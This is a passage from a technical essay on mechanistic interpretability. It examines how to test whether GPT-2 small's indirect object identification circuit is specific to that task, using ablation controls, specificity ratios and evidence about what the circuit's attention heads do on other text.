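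- Outputs resampled from another sentence. If "The keys to the cabinet" receives head outputs from "The key to the cabinet", any number information they carry now favours the wrong verb. This tests whether the heads can change the answer, and it can push accuracy below chance.

Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences are hard to imitate for subject-verb agreement. The nearest equivalent would be a subject like "the sheep", which can be singular or plural and so has no single right verb, but English has few such nouns. Li and Janson point out more generally that replacements designed for one task are usually hard to extend to others and take human ingenuity each time.

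In their mean-ablation runs, Li and Subramani averaged each component's output separately at every token position. When a sentence was longer than their longest reference input, they used the average over all positions for the extra tokens. For general text, a single average per head probably makes more sense, because the tenth token of a random web page has no particular role.

Miller and colleagues retested the isolated IOI circuit in 2024 and found that its score depends on the details of the ablation. When they cut connections instead of heads, at the circuit's own positions, the median score was well over 100%, compared with the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported. A score above 100% means that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and ablating at every position also lowered the score. Even computing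 the averages over more sentences raised it.

In the same year, Li and Janson compared how different ablation methods rank GPT-2 small's components by importance to IOI. Their reference ranking came from replacing each component's output with its value on a closely matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for their own method, which searches for the constant replacement that does the least damage. The choice of method therefore affects which components look important, as well as the size of their apparent importance.

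Later results are mixed on whether the choice of replacement activations matters. Senthil Kumar found circuits for completing Python documentation by replacing ablated activations with ones from corrupted prompts. With averages instead, the circuits in two models scored 0.00, but one in a third model still scored 0.92. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) ablated heads involved in "off-by-one addition", where every sum in the prompt is one too high. Accuracy on this task fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary addition rose to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a matched example. Li and Subramani found that accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 across pairs of tasks, for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

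*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports the most worrying case for a specificity test. It examined whether circuits extracted from one band of inputs performed better on that band than on others, which is a small test of specialization. With resampling, the circuits performed significantly better on their own band in every model. The advantage vanished with zero ablation, and with mean ablation it was not significant in any model.

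Large effects plausibly survive a change of method, while small ones often don't. If so, the IOI result may be fairly safe, but the SVA result could change because it depends on whether a small loss is real.

*Criterion I5 — Confound Control* recommends comparing mean, zero and resample ablation. If all three do similar damage, the damage is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one method. This is not conclusive, because all three can give later layers misleading inputs. For the median component on IOI, even resampling did nearly six times as much damage as Li and Janson's least damaging constant.

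Averages over general text seem best for the main test, because using them comes closest to creating one model without the circuit and testing it on every task. The experimenter should then repeat the test with averages from each task's own sentences. If SVA gets worse with general-text averages but not with SVA averages, the heads would be supplying something that all SVA sentences need, but not the subject's number. If SVA gets worse only with averages from three-name sentences, the most likely cause is the replacement itself.

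### Step 4: Ablate matched random heads

For the matched random control, the experimenter draws 26 of the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit and ablates them in the same way.

Matching the layers too would be better, since an early head can influence much more of the later computation than one near the output. But six of the 12 heads in layer 10 belong to the IOI circuit, so any control that matches the layers and avoids the circuit has to use the same remaining six. The random draws will therefore vary less than they appear to.

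Matching a control by layer can fail completely for larger circuits, because the control may have to include many of the circuit's own heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied groups of heads that support the use of repeated text. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024 heads, one such group contained 443 heads, including more than half of those in 17 layers. Ablating the group destroyed 97.1% of the model's ability to use repeated text. A control matched by layer destroyed 90.5%, but 222 of its heads belonged to the group. A control of the same size drawn only from heads outside the group destroyed 2.9%.

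The draws will also differ in how much damage they do. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* lists five heads in GPT-2 small that behave most like induction heads, and three of them, 5.1, 7.2 and 7.10, are outside the IOI circuit. A draw that includes all three may do much more damage than one that includes none, so the experimenter should report the spread as well as the average. The p-value is lowest when the circuit does more damage than every draw. That minimum is 0.01 with 99 draws and 1 in 6 with five.

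Both tasks need the random control. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) includes target tasks, control tasks and random heads in one table for GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, but it gives results for random heads only on the target tasks. Removing 133 name-copying heads lowered accuracy on a control task by 15%, and readers can't tell whether removing 133 random heads would have done the same.

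### Step 5: Measure the damage

Let $a_T$ be the intact model's accuracy on task $T$, and $a_T(C)$ its accuracy after ablating circuit $C$. *Internal Validity* defines necessity as the fraction of the original score that the ablation removes, and specificity as the ratio of two necessities:

$$N_T(C) = \frac{a_T - a_T(C)}{a_T}, \qquad R = \frac{N_{\text{IOI}}(C)}{N_{\text{SVA}}(C)}.$$

A circuit passes if $R$ is above 1. On the page's scale, values from 1 to 1.5 are weak, values from 1.5 to 3 are moderate, and values above 3 are strong.

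This formula ignores chance. A model that guesses still gets 50% of forced choices right, so $N_T$ is only about 0.5 when the ablation has destroyed everything the model knew. The fraction of above-chance performance lost, $D_T(C)$, corrects for this. With $c_T$ as the chance score,

$$D_T(C) = \frac{a_T - a_T(C)}{a_T - c_T}.$$

Li and Subramani correct their version of necessity differently, by subtracting the damage from ablating a matched random set $S$, so the numerator becomes $a_T(S) - a_T(C)$.

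*Criterion C3* also uses a ratio with a pass mark of 2, but it compares how well the circuit alone scores on each task. A specificity test based on ablation needs to compare how much removing the circuit damages each task. Suppose the IOI circuit included a bottleneck that every task needs. On its own, the circuit might do IOI well and SVA badly, which would give it a high ratio under *Criterion C3*, even though ablating it would ruin both tasks.

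Experimenters should measure the IOI figure themselves. *Internal Validity* misreads 0.46, the gap between the full model and the isolated circuit, as the logit difference after ablating the Name Mover Heads. It therefore treats the ablation as lowering the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.46, and lists a necessity of about 0.87 for those heads.

Li and Subramani's specificity gap reverses the comparison. A ratio compares two tasks after the same ablation, while the gap compares several ablations on the same task. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the experimenter ablates task $B$'s circuit. With $k$ tasks, the gap for task $A$ is

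$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means that ablating a task's own circuit harms performance on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit does. Computing the gap requires a circuit for at least one other task.

All of these measures summarize a dissociation matrix, which has a row for each ablated circuit, a column for each task, and the loss in each cell. If the large losses appear only in the cells that pair a circuit with its own task, the matrix shows a double dissociation, which *Internal Validity* describes as the strongest evidence of specificity. This pattern rules out one task simply being more fragile than the other, because a fragile task would suffer from both ablations.

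Africa's work shows that the SVA row may be hard to fill. On the most complex set of prompts, the SVA circuit grew to 125 heads and scored 80%, compared with 100% for the full model. A circuit of that size leaves out only 19 heads, so it must include at least seven of the IOI circuit's 26. The remaining heads would also be too few for a matched random control.

Accuracy can miss partial damage, because ablation may greatly shrink a model's preference for the right verb without reversing it. The results should therefore include logit differences as well as accuracies. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses both for subject-verb agreement (SVA), and counts a component as necessary if mean ablation brings the paper's measure of the "agreement gap" close to zero.

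The experimenter also has to decide what counts as no damage. Researchers often report "no significant drop" on a control task, which means only that the data are compatible with no drop. This will almost always be the result if the dataset is small enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablation turns 10 of 100 SVA answers from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The loss is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 13. The drop isn't significant, but the true loss could be as large as 13 points. With 2,000 sentences and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 4 to 8 points, and the same drop would be significant.

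Before running the test, the experimenter should choose the largest loss they would tolerate, perhaps 3 points. To show that the damage is negligible, they should then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Shi and colleagues' equivalence test for circuits instead passes a circuit unless a difference is detected, so a circuit can pass because there is too little data. Sentences built from the same template are not independent, so confidence intervals should account for this, for example by resampling whole templates.

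### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Heads ablated | IOI accuracy | SVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 90% |
| IOI circuit | 40% | 84% |
| Matched random heads | 95% | 85% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% |

Ablating the circuit lowers performance by 59 points on IOI and 6 on SVA. Ablating the same number of random heads lowers SVA performance by 5 points, so only 1 point of the SVA loss needs an explanation beyond the number of heads removed. On IOI, the corresponding excess is 55 points. These results strongly support the comparative claim. The containment claim also holds if the experimenter would tolerate a loss of this size on SVA and the confidence interval is narrow enough.

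The 40% on IOI is below chance. A model that had only lost the information about which name was repeated should score about 50%, so either the replacement values or the remaining components are pushing it towards the wrong name. Replacement values can do this in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with ones carrying reversed signals about the repeated name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. So it is safer to count only the drop to 50% as lost ability, which makes $D_{\text{IOI}}$ equal to 1, and report the last 10 points separately.

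Suppose that ablating the circuit lowers SVA accuracy to 50% and everything else stays the same. The model now does no better than guessing on either task. Ablating random heads still lowers SVA accuracy by only 5 points, so the number of heads ablated can't explain the loss. The circuit is clearly not specific to IOI, but some ratios don't make this obvious.

| Ratio of IOI damage to SVA damage | SVA falls to 84% | SVA falls to 50% |
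|---|---|---|
| *Internal Validity*'s formula | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost, with IOI counted down to 50% | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Li and Subramani's correction for random heads | 50 | 1.4 |

By *Internal Validity*'s standard, the circuit whose ablation wipes out agreement still passes, with "weak specificity". The ratio is above 1 because IOI started from a higher baseline and ended below chance. Correcting for both brings it to exactly 1.

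The ratio of 50 in the bottom row is no more trustworthy, because it comes from dividing by an excess SVA loss of only 1 point. As the circuit does better on the containment claim, this loss gets closer to zero and the ratio becomes less meaningful. If SVA accuracy had fallen to 84.9% instead of 84%, the ratio would be 500. At 85% it would be undefined, and at 86% it would be −50. With 1,000 SVA sentences, nine more correct answers would change the ratio from 50 to 500.

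This problem also occurs in published work. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) divided the effect of an ablation by an original difference of 0.00485, which made the ratio very large and the final score negative. Miller and colleagues found individual IOI sentences on which the circuit's score was tens of thousands of percent of the full model's. A ratio of average losses is therefore safer than an average of per-sentence ratios, but the losses should always appear next to it.

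If SVA accuracy is 50%, the model may have lost information about the subject's number, or it may have become so biased towards "are" that it gives this answer every time. Minimal pairs can distinguish these possibilities. If the model still favours "are" more strongly after "The keys to the cabinet" than after "The key to the cabinet", it has kept information about number and the ablation has added a bias. The replacement values would then be the likely source of that bias.

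The specificity gap can also hide this failure. Suppose ablating an SVA circuit lowers the IOI score by 9 points and the SVA score by 35. With the original numbers for the IOI circuit, the matrix shows a double dissociation, and the gaps are 59 − 9 = 50 points for IOI and 35 − 6 = 29 points for SVA. If ablating the IOI circuit instead lowers the SVA score by 40 points, SVA's gap becomes 35 − 40 = −5, but IOI's gap is still 50. Readers of a paper that reported only IOI's gap would not know about the 40-point drop on SVA.

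## Why the test is rarely run

Researchers who ablate a circuit rarely measure performance on an unrelated task. A brief search of the literature found no experiment that ablated the IOI circuit's 26 heads and measured subject-verb agreement (SVA), though one may exist. The most detailed account of this gap is an audit on the Mechanistic Validity website, which is useful but needs checking.

### One filled cell out of twelve

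Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit rates it well on necessity, sufficiency and the coherence of its explanation, but lists specificity as "Not tested". It presents the missing evidence as a dissociation matrix, with rows for the IOI, subject-verb agreement (SVA) and factual recall circuits, and columns for the IOI, SVA, factual recall and pronoun resolution tasks. Eleven of the twelve cells contain a question mark.

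The twelfth cell wrongly gives 87% as the fall in logit difference when the IOI circuit is ablated. In Wang and colleagues' "Interpretability in the Wild", 87% is how much of the logit difference the circuit retains when everything else is ablated, and the same audit reports this correctly under sufficiency. The paper gives no figure for removing all 26 heads, so based on its results the matrix should be empty.

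The audit contains at least two more mistakes. It lists a random baseline, but Wang and colleagues describe a naive circuit of 13 hand-picked heads. It also says that they inferred the link from the Duplicate Token Heads to the S-Inhibition Heads from the order of the layers, but they tested that route with path patching. None of this affects the "Not tested" verdict, because all of the paper's validation scores come from IOI sentences.

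Mechanistic Validity's home page names no author or institution, so it's unclear who runs the site. Its *Design Principles* mentions results "observed in this project", and the examples repeatedly use a subject-verb agreement (SVA) circuit, so the site probably accompanies a study of agreement.

### How far the gap extends

*Internal Validity* makes the much broader claim that no published circuit paper reports a formal specificity ratio against a related task. Li and Subramani's cross-task study comes close, but it reports differences in accuracy instead of ratios. Elsewhere, the Mechanistic Validity site calls double dissociation the specificity test that the field "most consistently skips". Its *Case Study* of the docstring circuit, which predicts parameter names in Python documentation, also marks specificity "Not tested".

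Other pages on the site give more credit for specificity. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* lists three mechanisms with evidence of it: induction heads, the greater-than circuit, and copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a token that the model is about to repeat wrongly.

The site gives little evidence for these claims. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of induction heads says that a double dissociation "holds", but then says that nobody has formally reported one. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of copy suppression records "minimal change" on general text and on tasks without repetition, but gives no numbers. Its one good argument is that ablating the copy suppression heads makes the model repeat itself more, and general damage would be unlikely to produce only that error.

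*Verdict Tier 3* also includes a sample verdict that gives the three Name Mover Heads a selectivity index of 14.2 against SVA. Readers could easily mistake this figure for a partial answer to whether the IOI circuit is specific, but the page cites no experiment for it, and according to the IOI audit, nobody has run the test. The figure is also implausible if the index is a ratio of damage. Knocking out those three heads reduces the logit difference on IOI by only 5%, so a ratio of 14.2 would require a loss of about 0.35% on SVA. The figure looks like a placeholder to show how a verdict should be written.

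### Researchers search for circuits one task at a time

None of these sources explains why researchers leave the test out. Researchers' working practices are documented, but any claim that those practices explain the omission is an inference.

A circuit project typically focuses on one task. Wang and colleagues designed their sentence templates, replacement values and score for IOI alone. Once researchers have found a circuit, they can reuse these materials for another test on the target task, but a control task needs its own set.

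Recent work follows the same pattern. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* checked its subject-verb agreement (SVA) circuits in two ways, both using SVA sentences. The circuits kept an average of 89.5–93.8% of the full model's accuracy. When the researchers removed the circuits' connections and kept all the others, accuracy fell to 0.89% or less.

One of Khadka's checks, ground-truth recovery, measures how many components of a published circuit the new method finds. This can pass an omission from one paper to the next. If nobody has shown that the published IOI circuit is specific, even a perfect match to it is no evidence of specificity.

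### Most evaluation standards leave it out

Standards for judging circuits rarely include a control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, proposes five dimensions for evaluating interpretability methods: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. It warns that covering even these five may require too many resources for large studies. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits on the inputs where each diverged most from the full model. This is a demanding test of whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but it doesn't measure how removing the circuit affects other tasks.

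*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a prompt for checking circuit claims automatically. The checklist covers sufficiency, necessity, sparsity, held-out data, causal interventions, null baselines and stability across random seeds. On a toy explanation of IOI, the tool found two faults: the explanation had not tried several initializations, and it had not explored ties when pruning the circuit. It could not have flagged a missing control task, because the checklist has no such item. (The paper does say that the list isn't exhaustive.)

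Even Mechanistic Validity does not consistently require a test of specificity. Its page *D — How to Choose an Instrument* sets the minimum for a first publication at necessity, sufficiency and separation from a baseline, and lists specificity under "Additional if time". *Verdict Tier 3* requires specificity for a circuit to count as "mechanistically supported", but the site's page on neuroscience requires only necessity and sufficiency for the same verdict.

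Benchmarks probably matter more than checklists, because people compete on them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark with public leaderboards, and IOI is one of its four tasks. Its circuit track scores methods for finding circuits. For each circuit $C$ in a network $N$, it computes

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference on the task and $\emptyset$ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the full network scores 1.

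A method has to supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. Plotting $f$ against the proportion of connections $k$ gives a curve, which the benchmark summarizes in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

One metric is higher for circuits that perform better. The other, CMD, measures any departure from the full network's behaviour, so its ideal value is 0. For IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75, while the best methods score 0.02 or 0.03.

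Both measures test whether a circuit is sufficient for the target task. The private test set uses new names and objects, but it only tests whether the circuit generalizes to other IOI sentences. Neither measure penalizes a method for choosing components that every other task also needs.

Mueller and colleagues write that a benchmark "is a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". If so, MIB is a claim that circuits should be faithful and small. It may well draw attention away from specificity, although researchers were neglecting specificity long before MIB came out in 2025.

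MIB could support the missing test, but not in GPT-2 small. When that model has to generate the answers itself, it gets 92% right on IOI and at most 9% on any of the other tasks, so ablation could barely lower its score on a control task. Qwen-2.5 0.5B is a better candidate because it gets 99% on IOI and 100% on simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. Researchers could ablate its IOI circuit and measure its multiple-choice score using data MIB has already released. This would be a demanding control because both tasks involve finding an answer in the prompt.

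### Reasons that are harder to document

The test may be rarely run because it is hard to design. The IOI circuit is defined partly by token positions that an ordinary subject-verb agreement sentence doesn't have. Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle, since GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, also connects interventions on circuits to a standard suite of language model benchmarks.

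Having to choose control tasks may also put researchers off. Faithfulness can be reported as one number, but if ablating the circuit doesn't hurt subject-verb agreement, a reviewer can still ask about pronouns, factual recall or arithmetic. This is a poor reason to skip the controls altogether.

Some researchers may skip the test because they expect the circuit to fail it. There's good evidence that they expect different tasks to share components. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a review of the field, has a section headed "Networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components". Wang and colleagues thought several heads in their circuit were involved in more than IOI, and *Some common confusion about induction heads* classifies four of the circuit's heads as general induction heads based on their behaviour.

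But a shared head may still be dispensable for SVA, so we can't predict from sharing alone whether the loss will be 2 points or 40.

### From validation scores to causal claims

Specificity may also go untested because readers and authors conclude more from a good score than it supports. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) call a version of this habit "validation metric substitution", in which a paper presents a high faithfulness score or a large ablation effect as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two.

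One coder first assessed ten papers, chosen deliberately rather than at random. Five made the substitution, including "Interpretability in the Wild", and three partly made it. The other two kept the score and the causal claim separate, and the main contribution of both was to criticize existing methods. Two other coders then rated 30 papers. Resolving their disagreements with a strict rule gave 19 papers that made the substitution, and a permissive rule gave 26.

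The exact counts deserve little weight. The two coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.43 on substitution and only 0.26 on whether papers disclosed their assumptions. Lin and Liu emphasize that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on its assumptions, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they would usually have missed one. The ten-paper audit searched the main texts and also found none, so the pattern is credible even though its frequency is uncertain.

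Lin and Liu's account of the IOI paper is also unreliable. They say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, when the circuit alone has 26. They also say that the paper never considered the possibility of parallel pathways, but its work on the Backup Name Mover Heads and the completeness criterion addresses it.

This audit also omits specificity. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions that papers should state: that the circuit includes all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. Researchers could state and test all three without measuring a second task.

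This omission is defensible, because specificity is a further claim, and nobody has to defend a claim they haven't made.

### Which claims require the test

A paper that claims only that these heads do IOI therefore doesn't need to test them on SVA. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of model behaviour, describes the IOI result narrowly, as an explanation of why the model has low loss on the IOI task, measured on a synthetic set of sentences. Wang and colleagues' evidence is the right kind for that claim, and a collapse in SVA performance wouldn't refute it.

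Mechanistic Validity takes the same view of induction heads. It marks their task specificity "N/A" because their discoverers presented them as a general mechanism, and it would be odd to criticize a general mechanism for being useful in many tasks.

Researchers should run the test if they claim that the circuit is dedicated to IOI or call it a module. The need is most pressing when they propose to remove or edit the circuit to change one ability, because whether the proposal works then depends on the damage to other tasks. A safety team that disables a circuit for a dangerous skill, for example, needs to test other tasks as well, because results on prompts about that skill don't show what else the model can no longer do.

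Claims that two tasks have separate mechanisms also need this test. Researchers sometimes compare the lists of components in two circuits, but the circuits might share only a few components, including the one head that both tasks depend on, or many heads that could be removed without affecting either task. Ablating each circuit and measuring both tasks distinguishes these cases.

Someone might also want to use the heads' activity to detect when the model is tracking who gave what to whom. Ablation alone isn't enough to justify this, because it doesn't show what the heads do when the text contains no indirect object. Even if the model could still do SVA without the 26 heads, they might be just as active on SVA sentences as on IOI ones, and the detector would constantly raise false alarms.

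## What the heads of the indirect object identification circuit do on other text

Researchers have studied many of the IOI heads, or their counterparts in larger models, on other tasks and on ordinary text. Most of these heads perform general functions that IOI requires, such as detecting repeated words or copying names. This is good evidence against the exclusivity claim, but much weaker evidence about how much ablating the whole circuit would reduce performance on another task.

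### Naming the colour of an object

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with the Colored Objects task. A typical prompt lists three things, as in "On the table, I see a red cup, a green pen and a black bowl", and then asks what colour the pen is. A solved example comes first, so that the model answers with a colour. GPT-2 Small does poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They first confirmed that it has an IOI circuit with the same kinds of heads as the one in GPT-2 Small.

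They traced both circuits backwards from the output with path patching and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both.

Both circuits begin with duplicate-token and induction heads, which detect that a word has occurred before ("John" in one task, "pen" in the other), and end with mover heads, which copy a word into the prediction. The heads in the middle differ. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about, which steers the mover heads towards the right colour. Blocking the content gatherer heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about what a random choice among three colours would give. When randomly chosen heads were blocked instead, accuracy was 49.9%.

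Merullo and colleagues concluded that the tasks share an algorithm as well as heads, since in both a repeated word determines what the model copies. To test this, they tried to make the Colored Objects circuit behave more like the IOI circuit by forcing three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, compared with 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

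The experimenters had to know which colours were wrong, so the rise in accuracy does not measure what GPT-2 Medium can do. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so its contribution is also nearly automatic. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because these heads work mainly through the movers. It suggests that the link between the two works for colours as well as names.

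However, GPT-2 Medium doesn't normally benefit from that link on Colored Objects. Without intervention, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, and patching their outputs slightly improved performance. Removing them should therefore do little harm to performance on Colored Objects, even though they are essential to IOI. The inhibition heads may be fairly specific to IOI despite the 78% overlap.

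Colored Objects was also a favourable choice of task. Merullo and colleagues picked it because solving it seemed to require a similar strategy, and they found much less overlap elsewhere. The IOI circuit shares only 3 of the 18 components in GPT-2 Medium's greater-than circuit, all of them induction heads. It shares 4 of the 16 components in a circuit for naming capital cities, all of them movers. (These fractions count only the second task's circuit. Counted that way, Colored Objects shares 25 of its 28 heads with IOI, or 89%.)

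The overlap also shrinks in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as movers on Colored Objects, so a head can play the same role in a second task without having one of the largest direct effects on it.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

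Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the IOI circuit's two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained this odd behaviour as part of a more general function: the head lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict if that word has already occurred in the text. For example, when earlier layers predict "love" as the completion of "All's fair in love and", head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. On an IOI sentence whose right answer is "Mary", the Name Mover Heads raise the score of "Mary", which has already occurred, so head 10.7 lowers it.

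To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data. They compared two ablations of the head's direct effect on the output. One replaced the whole effect with an average. The other preserved copy suppression and removed everything else, so that the head could only lower the scores of earlier words that the model was already inclined to repeat. The share of the effect that copy suppression explains is

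$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}},$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. $\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}$ is for the ablation that preserves copy suppression, and $\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}$ is for the full ablation. The result was 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where the full ablation changed the predictions most, it was 88.1%.

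Head 10.7 therefore has one main function across a very wide range of text, and this function can affect many tasks besides IOI. The head also ranks first among GPT-2 small's heads for "anti-induction", which means lowering the score of the word that would continue a repeated sequence.

This finding also revises Wang and colleagues' account of how the model recovers when the Name Mover Heads are ablated. Some of the recovery comes from the Backup Name Mover Heads, but the two negative heads account for 39% of it. When the Name Movers no longer promote "Mary", the right answer, the negative heads suppress it less. The same could happen on any task where one IOI head promotes an earlier word and another suppresses it. Ablating both heads would then have a smaller effect than the separate ablations would suggest.

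### What most heads do

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. For each head, they used the autoencoder's weights to find the ten features the head contributed to most, then looked at the text that activated those features.

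All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so the paper estimates that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. Another eight heads had only one or two features that didn't fit the rest, and four had features of exactly two kinds. The remaining 118 heads, or 82%, had more mixed roles. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has separate components for.

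The 90% figure is a rough estimate. Ten features may not cover all of a head's roles, in which case even fewer heads have a single purpose. But the count also depends on how broadly the annotator grouped the features. For instance, the annotator counted head 5.10 as having several roles because its features respond to different topics, although Kissane and colleagues say it could plausibly be a single-purpose "context" head.

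The notes on individual heads are more useful for this question than the total. They cover 12 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit.

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Main features on general text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | The word "of" |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | Repeated tokens |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | The previous token |
| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | Induction |
| 7.9 | S-Inhibition | Phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" |
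| 9.9 | Name Mover | Copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | Specific concepts, such as things done to eyes |
| 10.1 | Backup Name Mover | Physical and spatial properties, such as "up" and "hard" |
| 10.2 | Backup Name Mover | Copying digits and completing web links |
| 10.6 | Backup Name Mover | Official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | Completing words from capital letters |

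Heads 3.0, 4.11, 5.5, 6.9 and 9.9 do much the same on general text as on IOI sentences, but the Backup Name Movers mostly don't. Disabling all 26 heads therefore also disables backup heads that help with official titles and spatial descriptions, and that belong to the circuit only because they can take over when other heads fail.

Kissane and colleagues checked head 10.2 with an ablation that did not use the autoencoder. They built one dataset for copying digits, as in captions numbered "Image 2/8" and "Image 5/8", and another for completing links, then ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 caused the largest loss on both tasks, so at least one head in the IOI circuit has two measurable uses unrelated to names.

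Kissane and colleagues also clarified the signal that the Induction Heads pass on in IOI, which Wang and colleagues had described as the position of the repeated name. They replaced the outputs of the layers containing these heads with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra filler text. The model kept 93% of its logit difference as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%. So the signal mostly encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

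A feature in layer 3, which contains Duplicate Token Head 3.0, carries similar information for repeated words of all kinds, including "Tom", "Mandarin" and "tablets".

### Reuse of copying and repetition heads in later work

Later studies mostly confirm that the early heads are general. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks the model's weights into smaller parts and finds one in head 3.0 that responds to repeated tokens as well as repeated names. It also finds that S-Inhibition Head 8.6 writes a signal that suppresses names and pronouns, and that this signal reaches Name Mover 9.6. This suggests that the heads that act on a repeat are more specialized than the heads that detect it. If so, ablating the early heads should cause most of the damage to tasks without names.

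*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds a similar division. It ranks GPT-2 small's heads by how much their behaviour depends on the particular context, beyond what the token types in it would predict. The Name Mover Heads rank high, while Duplicate Token Heads 3.0 and 0.1 rank near the bottom. The IOI circuit's heads therefore don't behave as a group outside IOI.

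Induction heads also appear to be useful for ordinary language, not only for the random sequences researchers usually test them on. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied sentences that name the same option twice, using Llama-2-7B. Induction heads attended strongly to the earlier mention when there was a reason to repeat it, but not in a control condition. The study measured attention rather than the effect of ablating the heads, but its result fits what Merullo and colleagues found.

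The heads also handle variations on the standard IOI sentence. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a clause such as "Mary was happy", so that both names occurred twice. An algorithm that discards every repeated name should then have no answer left. GPT-2 small still gave the correct name the higher logit, although the logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12. The new circuit that Nainani and colleagues traced for these sentences contained all the original heads, with some extra connections.

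The original circuit in isolation did better on these sentences than the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72. Nainani and colleagues explain this as an artefact. The circuit includes the Duplicate Token Heads only at the second "John", so isolating it removed their output at the second "Mary" and left "John" as the only name to suppress. In the full model, head 8.6 divided its attention between the two. This is another reason to ablate heads at every position in a specificity test, since testing only the circuit's positions can miss what its heads do elsewhere.

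*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models with about a billion parameters and found that they differed in which heads are responsible for IOI and in which type of attention pattern matters. So whether GPT-2 small's IOI heads are general or specific to the task, we can't assume the same of another model's IOI heads.

### Number sequences and string edits

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for components of GPT-2 small shared by three tasks: continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. Four heads were important to all three tasks (0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1), but only 0.1, a Duplicate Token Head, is in the IOI circuit. Removing it from the combined circuit reduced performance by 44% on numerals, 79% on number words and 52% on months.

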